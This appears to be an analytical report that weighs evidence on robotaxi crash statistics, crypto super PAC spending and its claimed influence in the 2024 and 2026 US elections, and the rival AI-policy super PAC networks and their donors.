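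The researchers then assumed that every vehicle was self-driving, and that the cars saw better than people and never got drunk or tired but otherwise took the same risks. Only the crashes due to sensing errors alone (23%) or incapacitation (10%) would disappear, about a third of the total.

PAVE replied that 72% of the crashes were avoidable once speeding and law-breaking were counted, 39 points more than IIHS had estimated. IIHS found that planning and deciding errors, which include speeding and illegal manoeuvres, contributed to about 40% of crashes, so these errors account for almost all of the difference.

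PAVE and IIHS were therefore arguing about how companies will program the cars. PAVE assumed that the cars will obey the law, while IIHS asked what would happen if they drove like people, without claiming that they must. Alexandra Mueller, the IIHS study's lead author, said designers would have to put safety ahead of riders' preferences. PAVE's assumption is reasonable for a robotaxi company, which sets the speed for every trip, and Waymo says it designs its cars to follow the speed limit. The assumption is less reasonable for cars sold to people who like driving fast, because the maker could lose customers to a rival whose cars speed.

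Even so, 72% is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. A planning error can contribute to a crash without being enough to cause it, and a legal speed can still be too fast for a wet road. The IIHS figure is also optimistic because it depends on sensors working perfectly and systems never malfunctioning.

Neither figure accounts for crashes that software would cause. In the Tempe crash, according to IIHS, Uber's system at first struggled to identify the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, at the side of the road, then failed to predict that she would cross and failed to carry out the right evasive manoeuvre.

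### Waymo's own numbers

Waymo's crash rate can now be measured directly instead of estimated from old crashes. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo divides the number of crashes it must report to NHTSA by those miles, then compares the result with the rate of police-reported crashes of ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas. Both rates exclude freeways and include crashes regardless of fault.

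| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

The top row depends on very few crashes. Waymo counts 55 fewer serious crashes than it would expect from human drivers, a 95% reduction, which means about 58 were expected and three happened. A count that small can vary a lot by chance. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also relies on police reports to decide which injuries were serious, and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Two more serious cases would lower the reduction to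 91%. Even the lowest of these figures would still be a very good result for Waymo.

The injury figure is less affected by chance, because it covers about 180 crashes, but it depends on an adjustment. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo's researchers raise the human rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Some adjustment is clearly right, since Waymo must report every known injury crash and ordinary drivers often don't report theirs. But 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage slightly.

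The gains vary a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 it would have expected from human drivers. For rear-end crashes, the numbers were 88 and 169. Waymo's cars can avoid running red lights, but they can't do as much about inattentive drivers behind them.

Waymo's staff developed these methods and published them in peer-reviewed papers. The 2025 paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* covered 56.7 million miles and found no type of crash in which the cars had a significantly higher rate than human drivers. Waymo also lets anyone download its mileage and the list of crashes it counted, so outsiders can repeat the calculations.

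Waymo claims more in its publicity than its data support. Waymo (2026) calls the evidence "unequivocal" and says that at least 841 people avoided injuries. The 841 is the estimated difference in the number of injury crashes, and it would be about 510 without an adjustment for unreported crashes. The estimate also depends on the assumption that a person would otherwise have driven every mile that Waymo's cars drove, but many of those miles were driven with nobody in the car.

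### Better than which driver?

The percentages depend on the human drivers in the comparison as well as on the cars. Waymo's injury rates are similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. But its rate is 90% below the human rate in San Francisco and only 65% below it in Los Angeles, because the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's researchers weight the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This is fairer than a citywide average, since robotaxis spend much of their time on busy streets, but it makes the percentages depend partly on a model.

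Average crash rates for human drivers include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) points out. Those averages suit a city that wants to know how its crash rate will change as robotaxis replace ordinary driving, but they are too easy a test for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober, attentive taxi driver. Waymo has compared its system with a model of an attentive driver in simulation, but says it can't produce a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and alert.

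Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re made a tougher comparison, using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), they found 92% fewer injury claims against Waymo than against human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than against drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. The age of people's cars therefore explains little of the gap. Their study doesn't separate sober drivers from drunk ones, and Waymo helped produce it.

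Empty cars also complicate comparisons of injury rates. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Unlike a private car, which always has at least a driver, an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to injure. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that deploy airbags fell by as much as injury crashes did.

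That answers the question about crashes per mile well, but it leaves out the extra miles driven without passengers. If half its miles were empty, 82% fewer injury crashes per mile would become about 64% fewer per mile with a passenger, compared with a private car. Human taxi drivers also drive empty between fares, so the gap with them would shrink less.

Waymo miscalculates how much total driving would have to increase before its service caused more crashes overall. It says more than 80%, but at a crash rate 80% lower, driving would have to grow about fivefold, so the error understates Waymo's own case.

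### An outside count

IIHS published its own comparison in July 2026. Its researchers collected the crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies had sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates and any incidents that weren't crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, which left 736 crashes. After reading the descriptions, they judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of these crashes to the police. Of those, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

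Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate 81% below. Allowing for chance, the 68% could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. The injury result is almost identical to Waymo's own figure, although IIHS used a different method.

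Companies had to report incidents as small as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, which human drivers don't report to the police. Excluding 78% of the crashes is therefore less suspicious than it sounds, though Hughes (2026) was sceptical in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*. The result would also hold if many of the exclusions were wrong. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes. To erase the difference, the researchers would have had to wrongly reject about 139 of Waymo's driverless crashes, which is almost a quarter of all the crashes they rejected across all the companies. The human figures also leave out crashes that people should have reported but didn't, which favours the human drivers.

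The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss, and it contrasts with the 90% reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports there. Both findings can be true, since IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property, but they would give residents very different impressions of Waymo's safety.

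The IIHS analysis is the closest thing to an independent replication. IIHS doesn't sell robotaxis, and it published the unflattering Austin figure, but it had to rely on Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions. Waymo's website also features praise from the institute's chief research officer, under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher, also viewed Waymo's methods favourably, but Waymo chose her comment and published it in its own *From the road* (2026).

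The results don't show how safe other companies' cars are. In *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS announcement, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) limit their findings to the driverless vehicles they studied. They found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi service, and 10 involving Zoox. Neither company published its mileage, so outsiders can't tell whether those counts are high or low for the distance driven.

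*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that reports to NHTSA, which avoids the need for the missing mileage data. Its results for intersections and single-vehicle crashes point in the same direction as Waymo's. But the mix doesn't show how often cars crash. A company whose cars crashed twice as often as human drivers in every situation would have the same mix of crash types as human drivers.

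### Deaths

Strickland's claim was about fatal crashes, where the evidence is most limited. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to show a statistically significant difference in deaths.

Even if no one had died in a crash involving Waymo's cars over their 271 million miles, that would barely count as evidence that they are safer than average drivers. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and about 35,000 people die in crashes, or a little over one per 100 million miles. At that rate, crashes involving average drivers would kill about three people over 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous as average drivers, they would still have a one-in-twenty chance of driving that far without a death.

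Waymo's researchers have also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put a simulated Waymo in place of one of the drivers. It avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because the simulation only replays crashes that human drivers had, it can't uncover fatal mistakes that only software would make.

The reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths much more plausible than it was in 2017. Waymo's cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week, so their effect on deaths may be directly measurable within a year or two.

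### What crash rates leave out

Smart Cities Dive notes that Waymo's cars have driven into flooded streets, passed stopped school buses and got in the way of emergency vehicles. Crash rates include such incidents only if they lead to a collision, but a patient can die because an ambulance was delayed. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed. Police data on human drivers leave out such crashes too, so the comparison is fair but incomplete.

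Waymo's safety comparison also covers a limited range of driving conditions. The cities in it get no appreciable snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Freeways are the biggest gap. Waymo excludes its freeway miles because it says they are too few to analyse, but one of its most serious known faults occurs on freeways. TechSpot reports that Waymo recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis because they could drive into freeway construction zones.

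### The opponents' claims

Critics of robotaxis also misuse numbers. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. Quoting only the tripling is misleading because it reflects the growth of the fleet.

A less obvious mistake is to compare human crashes per mile with a robotaxi company's rate. The United States had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so 3.3 is the right comparison. Using 1.9 would make robotaxis that crash as often as human drivers look about 75% worse.

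The 2020 IIHS study is also easy to misuse. Its estimate that self-driving cars would prevent only a third of crashes applies to cars that take the same risks as people, so it isn't a limit on what self-driving cars can prevent. The incidents involving flooded streets and school buses don't prove that robotaxis are more dangerous overall, because human drivers have such incidents too. A fair comparison would need the rate for each.

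| Claim | Who uses it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver error causes 94% of crashes | The industry coalition in 2017; NHTSA until 2022 | Wrong as stated |
| Half of Lyft's rides, and a commercial Ford, would be self-driving by 2021 | Lyft and Ford, through the coalition | Wrong |
| Self-driving cars could avoid 72% of crashes | PAVE | Untested; depends on how companies program the cars |
| Self-driving cars crash less often than people | The industry generally | Supported for Waymo on city streets without snow; untested for other companies |
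| Self-driving cars will reduce deaths | The coalition, PAVE | Untested; plausible for Waymo |
| At least 841 people avoided injury | Waymo | Right direction, but too precise |
| Self-driving cars can prevent only a third of crashes | Critics who cite IIHS | Wrong as stated |
| More robotaxi crashes mean more dangerous robotaxis | Critics who cite raw counts | Wrong as stated |
| Robotaxis endanger people in ways that crash rates miss | Critics who cite school buses and emergency vehicles | True of particular incidents; untested as a comparison with human drivers |

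## How crypto's super PACs turn money into leverage

Self-driving car companies fund organisations that argue their product is safe. Crypto companies have put far more money into elections, mostly without promoting their product. Kopecki (2026), in *Crypto blitzes midterms with $176 million to support allies*, interviewed industry strategists, campaign staff and watchdogs, who said the super PACs' main donors want lasting relationships with the people who win office, rather than to win voters over to digital currencies. Those relationships are easier to build when politicians believe that crypto money can end their careers.

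### After FTX

Before Fairshake, crypto's best-known political donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the exchange FTX. He spent more than $40 million on the 2022 elections, mostly on Democrats, and later claimed to have given Republicans about as much through groups that don't name their donors. FTX collapsed around the time of the election, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for an $8 billion fraud. Members of both parties had been working together on crypto bills, but the collapse ended any momentum, according to *Crypto has become one of the most powerful forces in political donations* (Schwartz, 2024).

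The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, eventually imposed more than $6 billion in penalties on crypto firms in 98 cases. Executives called this "regulation by enforcement", meaning that SEC chair Gary Gensler was suing companies instead of telling them the rules. Kristin Smith, who helped set up the industry's Blockchain Association, told Kopecki that "the only way out was to show political force". In 2023 the industry launched Fairshake and Stand With Crypto, an advocacy nonprofit that grades politicians on their friendliness to the industry. Faryar Shirzad, Coinbase's policy chief, designed both.

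Companies have a reasonable interest in knowing the rules before a regulator sues them, but the lawsuits began before Gensler led the SEC. The agency sued the payments company Ripple in the last days of the first Trump administration. By spring 2024 it wanted nearly $2 billion in penalties, while Ripple argued for no more than $10 million. Public Citizen found that four of the eight companies then funding crypto super PACs had settled SEC charges or were still fighting them. Ripple had given Fairshake's network $48 million by that August, a small fraction of the penalty the SEC had sought.

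### Three committees, a few donors

Fairshake, the lead committee, passes money to Defend American Jobs, which works in Republican races, and Protect Progress, which works in Democratic ones. Citation Needed also counts an advocacy nonprofit, the Cedar Innovation Foundation, as part of the network. In 2024 Cedar ran online advertisements aimed at two Democratic senators who were sceptical of crypto, Sherrod Brown of Ohio and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts.

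Having an arm for each party lets the network spend in either party's primary under a name that suits the voters there. PaidForPolitics' *Who is spending to shape crypto regulation?* (2026) shows that in the 2026 elections the Republican arm, Defend American Jobs, spent $105.0 million, about two-thirds of the network's total. The Democratic arm, Protect Progress, spent $30.3 million, and Fairshake itself spent $19.4 million.

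Coinbase, Ripple and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz supplied about two-thirds of the $202.9 million that Fairshake had raised by August 2024, according to *Big Crypto, Big Spending* (Claypool, 2024), a Public Citizen report. Public Citizen also joined a complaint to the FEC alleging that Coinbase's $25 million contribution to Fairshake broke the ban on contributions from federal contractors, because Coinbase had a contract with the US Marshals Service.

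For the 2026 elections, Ripple had given the network $48.5 million and Coinbase $33 million by the end of March. Andreessen Horowitz moved most of its money to AI. Americans for Financial Reform traced $74 million from the firm and its founders to the main crypto and AI committees, and Public Citizen found that $50 million of this went to Leading the Future, an AI super PAC. That leaves about $24 million for crypto, down from $44 million in 2024.

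Together, crypto super PACs, including a few outside the Fairshake network, spent more in 2026 than in 2024 but spread most of it more thinly. The figures below come mainly from White.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by crypto super PACs | $132.9 million | $170.5 million |
| Seats | 67 | 100 |
| Median per seat | $817,000 | $367,000 |
| Ohio Senate race | $40.1 million | $64 million |
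| Ohio's share of the total | 30% | 38% |
| Most spent helping a Democrat in a general election | About $10 million | About $1 million |
| Win rate Fairshake claimed | 91% | 92% |

Kopecki gives a larger figure for Fairshake's spending in 2024, $196 million, which probably includes transfers to its affiliates.

### The method

The network raises its money early and makes sure that politicians know about it. It had more than $140 million by August 2025, over a year before the midterms. By the start of 2026 it had $193 million (Daodu, 2026, *Fairshake Has $193 Million for the Midterms*). Announcing a fund costs nothing, and the announcement reaches every member of Congress, including those the network will never spend money on.

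Fairshake can worry candidates more by leaving its spending plans vague. In early 2024 it said it would spend on the Senate races in Ohio and Montana without saying for whom. Both states had Democratic senators who were sceptical of crypto and faced hard elections. Montana's Jon Tester then voted for a bill the industry wanted. By late August Fairshake had said it would spend against Ohio's Sherrod Brown, but it had announced nothing further about Montana. Claypool reads this as an implicit promise to leave alone candidates who change their position. Tester's vote is weak evidence of a deal, because he was defending a seat in a state that Trump had won and so had other reasons to move towards the centre, but it is also the kind of outcome that an unspecified threat would produce.

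The network then spends very large sums on a few races, mostly against people it regards as critics, though they don't have to be prominent opponents of crypto. It spent $10 million in California campaigning against Katie Porter, who favoured strict financial regulation but hadn't taken any real position on the industry. One crypto advocate told Mueller (2025), in *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*, that the aim of overwhelming a few races was "to build up this kind of mystique".

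Heavy spending can also protect an ally. In 2026 Fairshake's network spent $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent running for the Senate in Nebraska, although Osborn had spoken positively about crypto. His opponent, the Republican senator Pete Ricketts, sat on the Senate Banking Committee and had voted for the industry's main bill.

Most races get much less. In 2026, crypto super PACs spent about $150,000 on each of 26 seats. White calls this the "back the winners" strategy, because the money goes to candidates who are almost certain to win anyway. She argues that it rewards loyalty to the industry and improves the PACs' win rate. Stand With Crypto's 2024 endorsements followed a similar pattern. White found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) that 32 of the 39 candidates it endorsed were incumbents, and 27 had at least a 90% chance of winning.

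Industry strategists don't really dispute this. They told Kopecki they look for candidates who already have a chance of winning and can help once they reach Congress. Other industries donate to safe incumbents for the same reason.

A moderate sum can do the most in a primary. In a district that always elects Democrats, the Democratic primary decides who goes to Congress, and relatively few people vote in it. Americans for Financial Reform found that Fairshake typically spends in the primary of the party likely to win the seat. In Texas's 18th district, for example, crypto and AI committees spent $6.4 million to help Christian Menefee beat Al Green, a crypto sceptic.

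Fairshake publishes its win rate. A legislator who reads that its side won nine races in ten may conclude that opposing the network is dangerous, without asking how many of those races were competitive.

### Ohio in 2024

Sherrod Brown was the obvious target in 2024 because he chaired the Senate Banking Committee, which handles crypto legislation, and was defending a seat in a state that was becoming more Republican. In August, Fairshake pledged $12 million to help his opponent, Bernie Moreno, a businessman who had worked with the technology behind crypto. Defend American Jobs ended up spending $40.1 million on the race.

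Moreno won by 50.1% to 46.5%, a margin of about 206,000 votes out of 5.7 million, according to Akashic's *Ohio 2024 Senate Election*. Fairshake said of Sherrod Brown, the incumbent he beat, that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Senator Tim Scott, who took over the Banking Committee, told a crypto conference that the industry had literally put Moreno in the Senate.

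That may be true, but the result doesn't prove it. To decide the race, the spending would have had to switch about 103,000 votes from Brown to Moreno, or 1.8% of those cast. That is almost $400 per switched vote, which is expensive but not absurd.

The simpler explanation for Brown's loss is that Donald Trump won Ohio by 11.2 points on the same day. Brown lost by 3.6, more than seven points better than his party's presidential candidate. He might have done better still without $40 million of advertising against him, but any Democrat would have struggled in Ohio that year. The race was also the most expensive Senate contest of 2024, and voters saw many ads that had nothing to do with Fairshake.

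### The overlap with AIPAC

A different problem with Fairshake's other 2024 victories is that another large spender was often involved. In 61 of the 65 congressional races where the network spent money, Mueller also found money from the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), the main pro-Israel lobby, counting its employees, its PAC and its super PAC. These included all 29 races that Fairshake's lead committee entered.

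Two people with direct knowledge of Fairshake's internal discussions told Mueller that this was deliberate. One said Fairshake's executives took "a lot of their cues from AIPAC", largely to get a headline from a race that looked safe. The other said Fairshake was mostly "drafting off of" AIPAC. Fairshake's spokesperson called the story "all BS", and the network says it chooses candidates based only on crypto policy.

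The overlap in 61 of 65 races is weaker evidence of copying than it seems. AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates that year, when voters were filling only about 470 seats. If Fairshake had picked its 65 races at random, about 50 would probably have included an AIPAC candidate. Both groups also tend to support incumbents, which would raise the number further without any copying. Mueller's definition is also broad, since a donation from one AIPAC employee could be enough for a race to count.

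The timing of the biggest House races is better evidence:

- Jamaal Bowman, New York. AIPAC's super PAC spent $9.87 million against him from 13 May. Fairshake spent $2.08 million from 14 June.
- Cori Bush, Missouri. AIPAC's super PAC spent $5.24 million against her from 29 May. Fairshake spent $1.41 million from 24 July.

AIPAC's super PAC entered both races at least a month earlier than crypto's and spent at least about four times as much. Bowman and Bush both lost. Crypto money may have helped defeat them, but it is hard to believe it was decisive. Still, a nervous member of Congress might have counted them among the politicians crypto had beaten.

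AIPAC's involvement doesn't explain all of Fairshake's spending. Fairshake spent earlier and far more than AIPAC in close House races in Arizona, Texas and Washington. It also spent about $20 million on Democratic Senate candidates in Arizona and Michigan, in races where AIPAC spent very little. AIPAC didn't oppose Brown in Ohio. It didn't oppose Porter either, but it gave $5 million to a super PAC supporting Adam Schiff, who won the seat. Fairshake probably chose its biggest races on its own, but it seems to have followed AIPAC into some of the cheaper ones it won.

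### Ohio in 2026

Brown ran again two years later, for the seat JD Vance had left to become vice president. He faced Jon Husted, a Republican the governor had appointed to it. Grigera Naón reports that crypto super PACs spent more than $40 million supporting Husted and $24 million opposing Brown.

Sherrod Brown beat Jon Husted, leading 48.5% to 46.6% with 88% of the estimated vote counted when CNN called the race (Stevenson, 2026, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*). The crypto industry's spending against Brown was 60% higher than in 2024, and his margin improved by more than five points.

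Neither this result nor the 2024 one proves whether the money worked, because political conditions had reversed in between. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Stevenson before the vote that the biggest factor was the collapse in Trump's popularity. Democrats also won Republican-held Senate seats in Texas, North Carolina and South Carolina that night.

The candidates were different too. Jessica Taylor of the Cook Political Report, which rates how competitive races are, said that Brown "functions more as the incumbent" (quoted in Ballotpedia's *Appointed senator and former senator face off*, 2026). Brown had held the state's other Senate seat for three terms, while Husted had been a senator for less than two years and had never won a Senate election. Before the primary, Brown had $17 million in the bank and Husted had $8.1 million.

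CBS News' *Ohio Senate race set between Jon Husted, Sherrod Brown* (2026) reports that the main Republican Senate super PAC reserved $79 million of advertising in Ohio, and its Democratic counterpart started with $40 million. Crypto's $64 million added to the large advantage in outside money that Husted already had, and additional advertising probably changes fewer minds once a state is saturated with it.

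Fairshake's leverage depended on Armstrong's claim that opposing crypto ends careers, and the politician who was the best evidence for that claim is going back to the Senate. Husted lost narrowly in a terrible year for Republicans and might have lost badly without Fairshake's money, but a narrow loss does not support Armstrong's claim.

### What a 92% win rate means

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of the 93 races it spent in (92%). White sorted the same races into those where Fairshake's side was a clear or likely favourite and those that were competitive.

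| Measure | Won | Races | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's own count | 86 | 93 | 92% |
| White's count, all races | 84 | 92 | 91% |
| Fairshake's side was favoured | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive races | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| Competitive primaries and special elections | 9 | 14 | 64% |
| Competitive races in November | 1 | 4 | 25% |

The success rate is even lower when measured by money. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake's network spent backed candidates who lost. Of this, $58.6 million went to the three who lost competitive races in November: Husted in Ohio, and the House Republicans Bryan Steil in Wisconsin and Bill Huizenga in Michigan. Most of the rest went to lost primaries, including $10.3 million spent trying to stop Juliana Stratton from winning the Democratic Senate nomination in Illinois.

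Fairshake's and White's overall counts differ by one race and one loss, and they can nearly be reconciled. In October Fairshake said that 53 of its 58 candidates in primaries and special elections had won, so it had lost five. It then spent on 34 races in November (Lang and Price, 2026, *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*) and lost three. That makes 92 races and eight losses, which matches White's count, but Fairshake counts only seven losses. Huizenga's race was still too close to call the day after the election, so a count made around then could easily have left out his defeat. The 93rd race in Fairshake's count may be one that White excludes. Her breakdown of crypto spending lists a few contests without a result, including one candidate who won a primary and then withdrew.

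Fairshake's figure is accurate to within about a percentage point, but it is a poor measure of influence. If a committee backed 74 favourites who all won and chose sides by coin toss in 18 other races, it would expect to win 83 of the 92 races, or 90%, without influencing any voters. That is one fewer than the 84 Fairshake won.

A committee can also raise its win rate cheaply by backing candidates in safe seats. If its candidates had won 10 of 18 competitive races, its rate would be 56%. Spending $150,000 on the winner in each of 26 safe seats would raise that to 82% for less than $4 million.

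White's totals agree with figures Fairshake released, but her method has weaknesses. The main one is that if Fairshake's early spending in a primary puts its candidate ahead in the polls, White may classify the race as safe and give the money no credit. Her classifications can also overstate Fairshake's influence. She includes Menefee among the winners of competitive primaries, but Americans for Financial Reform notes that many observers thought he was very likely to win from the start.

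Eighteen races are also too few to show whether Fairshake is good at winning close ones. With 10 wins, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

Measuring by money has the opposite problem, because Ohio's Senate race dominates the total. Of the $170.5 million that all crypto super PACs spent, about $87 million, or roughly half, backed losing candidates. Without Ohio, that share falls to a little over a fifth. Ohio should still count when judging the strategy, since donors spent more to win it than any other race, but the high losing share is mostly due to that one race.

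These rates can't show how many races the money changed. Measuring that would require comparing Fairshake's candidates with similar candidates who got nothing, in the same year and with the same odds before the spending started. The closest available evidence is Fairshake's record in competitive races, where it did about as well as chance.

### The industry's side

Fairshake can reasonably argue that 2026 went better than the headlines suggested. Crypto committees spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of that backed winners. They spent nearly $8 million on Andy Barr's primary in Kentucky, and he went on to win the retiring Mitch McConnell's Senate seat. In Nebraska, Ricketts kept his seat. Fairshake backed 32 House candidates in November, 19 Republicans and 13 Democrats, and all but two won, according to White's figures.

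Those House members may matter more to the industry than Brown does, because most bills need hundreds of votes and the industry is trying to build a lasting majority. Stand With Crypto gave an "A" to 96 members of Congress when it launched and gives one to 332 now. The group sets the grades itself, and politicians can earn a good one without Fairshake's help, so the increase doesn't show how much Fairshake's spending achieved. But it suggests that crypto's position in Congress was much stronger in 2026 than when Fairshake began, even though the Senate had blocked the industry's main bill that September.

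But winning made the industry less bipartisan. In 2024 it spent about $10 million each on the Democratic Senate candidates Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, which angered some Republicans, while its support for Moreno led the Democratic donor Ron Conway to break with the network. The industry took fewer such risks in 2026. About 74% of crypto super PAC money helped Republicans, and the network spent no more than about $1 million on any Democrat in a general election. Democrats then won both houses of Congress, and Steil, who had chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, lost his seat.

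Crypto money may also be becoming a liability for candidates who receive it. Lang and Price report that some progressives won Democratic primaries partly by attacking their opponents' ties to the industry, and that lobbyists were asking whether the industry had backed the right people. Jaret Seiberg, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, saw the results as "souring the political environment for crypto". If he is right, the industry's next pledge to spend in a Democratic primary may give it less leverage than its 2024 pledge in Maryland did, because candidates could decide that being attacked by the industry helps them.

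Fairshake has shown no sign of stopping, and crypto committees have money left over for 2028. Industry strategists told Kopecki they are planning for 2029, when the president is unlikely to have as much personal money in crypto as Trump does. After the election, Fairshake's spokesman, Geoff Vetter, said members of Congress "will have a choice" to protect consumers and jobs or to "fight progress".

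## The rival AI networks and the 2026 elections

AI's political donors copied the structure of crypto's Fairshake, with a lead super PAC, an arm for each party and a nonprofit. But unlike crypto's donors, who all wanted much the same thing from Congress, AI's donors disagree. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to support candidates who want light regulation and a single national standard. Public First set up a rival network a few months later to support candidates who want stronger safeguards. The two then spent more than $20 million on opposite sides of one Manhattan primary.

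### Two networks, one design

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen, $25 million; Ben Horowitz, $25 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to the nonprofit only; its chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million; employees of AI companies |
| Arm for Democratic races | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm for Republican races | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
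| Linked nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Money raised, by its own account | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |

FEC filings reported in Sataua (2026), *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, show that Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave Leading the Future $75 million between them, almost as much as its lead committee had raised in total by the end of March. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) lists smaller donors, including the AI company Perplexity, Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and Ron Conway, the investor who had broken with Fairshake over Ohio.

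At its launch, Leading the Future promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI. Public First Action wants frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to disclose more about how they manage risks. It also wants export controls on AI chips and rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to the February announcement of its first gift from Anthropic (2026).

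The networks disagree most about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, but even there they are closer than their advertising suggests. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's leaders, told CNBC that he wanted a "broad, national, consistent framework" and denied that the group opposed state laws. Brad Carson, who leads Public First Action, said preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law. Both could therefore accept a national standard, but they disagree about how strong it must be before states lose the power to go further.

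Both sides also have commercial reasons for their positions. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, and lighter rules would help the companies it owns stakes in. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and rules close to Anthropic's existing practice would cost it less than they cost its rivals. The policies Anthropic supports would, as it says, mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, but it could still gain an advantage if its competitors find the rules harder to meet. Molly White told NPR that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition" between OpenAI and Anthropic (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*).

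### Who paid for Public First's campaigns

Anyone can look up who funded Leading the Future's super PAC. Public First's main donors are harder to identify, even though the group calls for transparency in its policy platform.

Jobs and Democracy, the network's Democratic arm, received nearly $10 million from Public First Action and $3.3 million from the Public First super PAC in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios. The super PAC's share can be traced to its donors, and much of it came from Anthropic's executives and staff. But Public First Action, a nonprofit that doesn't have to publish its donors, supplied about three-quarters of the network's money for its Democratic arm that quarter, when the Manhattan primary was held.

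Those donors probably did not include Anthropic, whose terms rule out election spending. By the end of June, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, of which Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The public doesn't know who gave the other $60 million or more. Carson told CNBC that these donors included employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, but no public list exists to check this against.

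Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, is just as opaque, and it had about $50 million in cash at the end of August.

### What Anthropic's condition prevents

Anthropic's February announcement of its first $20 million didn't mention any restriction on elections, and many news outlets assumed that the money would pay for campaign advertising. In April, the company disclosed a restriction that covered federal elections. In July, it said that both gifts also excluded state and local races.

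If Public First Action keeps to those terms, it can't pass Anthropic's $40 million to its super PACs or spend it on ads telling people how to vote. This limits the network, which had to find other money for its largest campaign.

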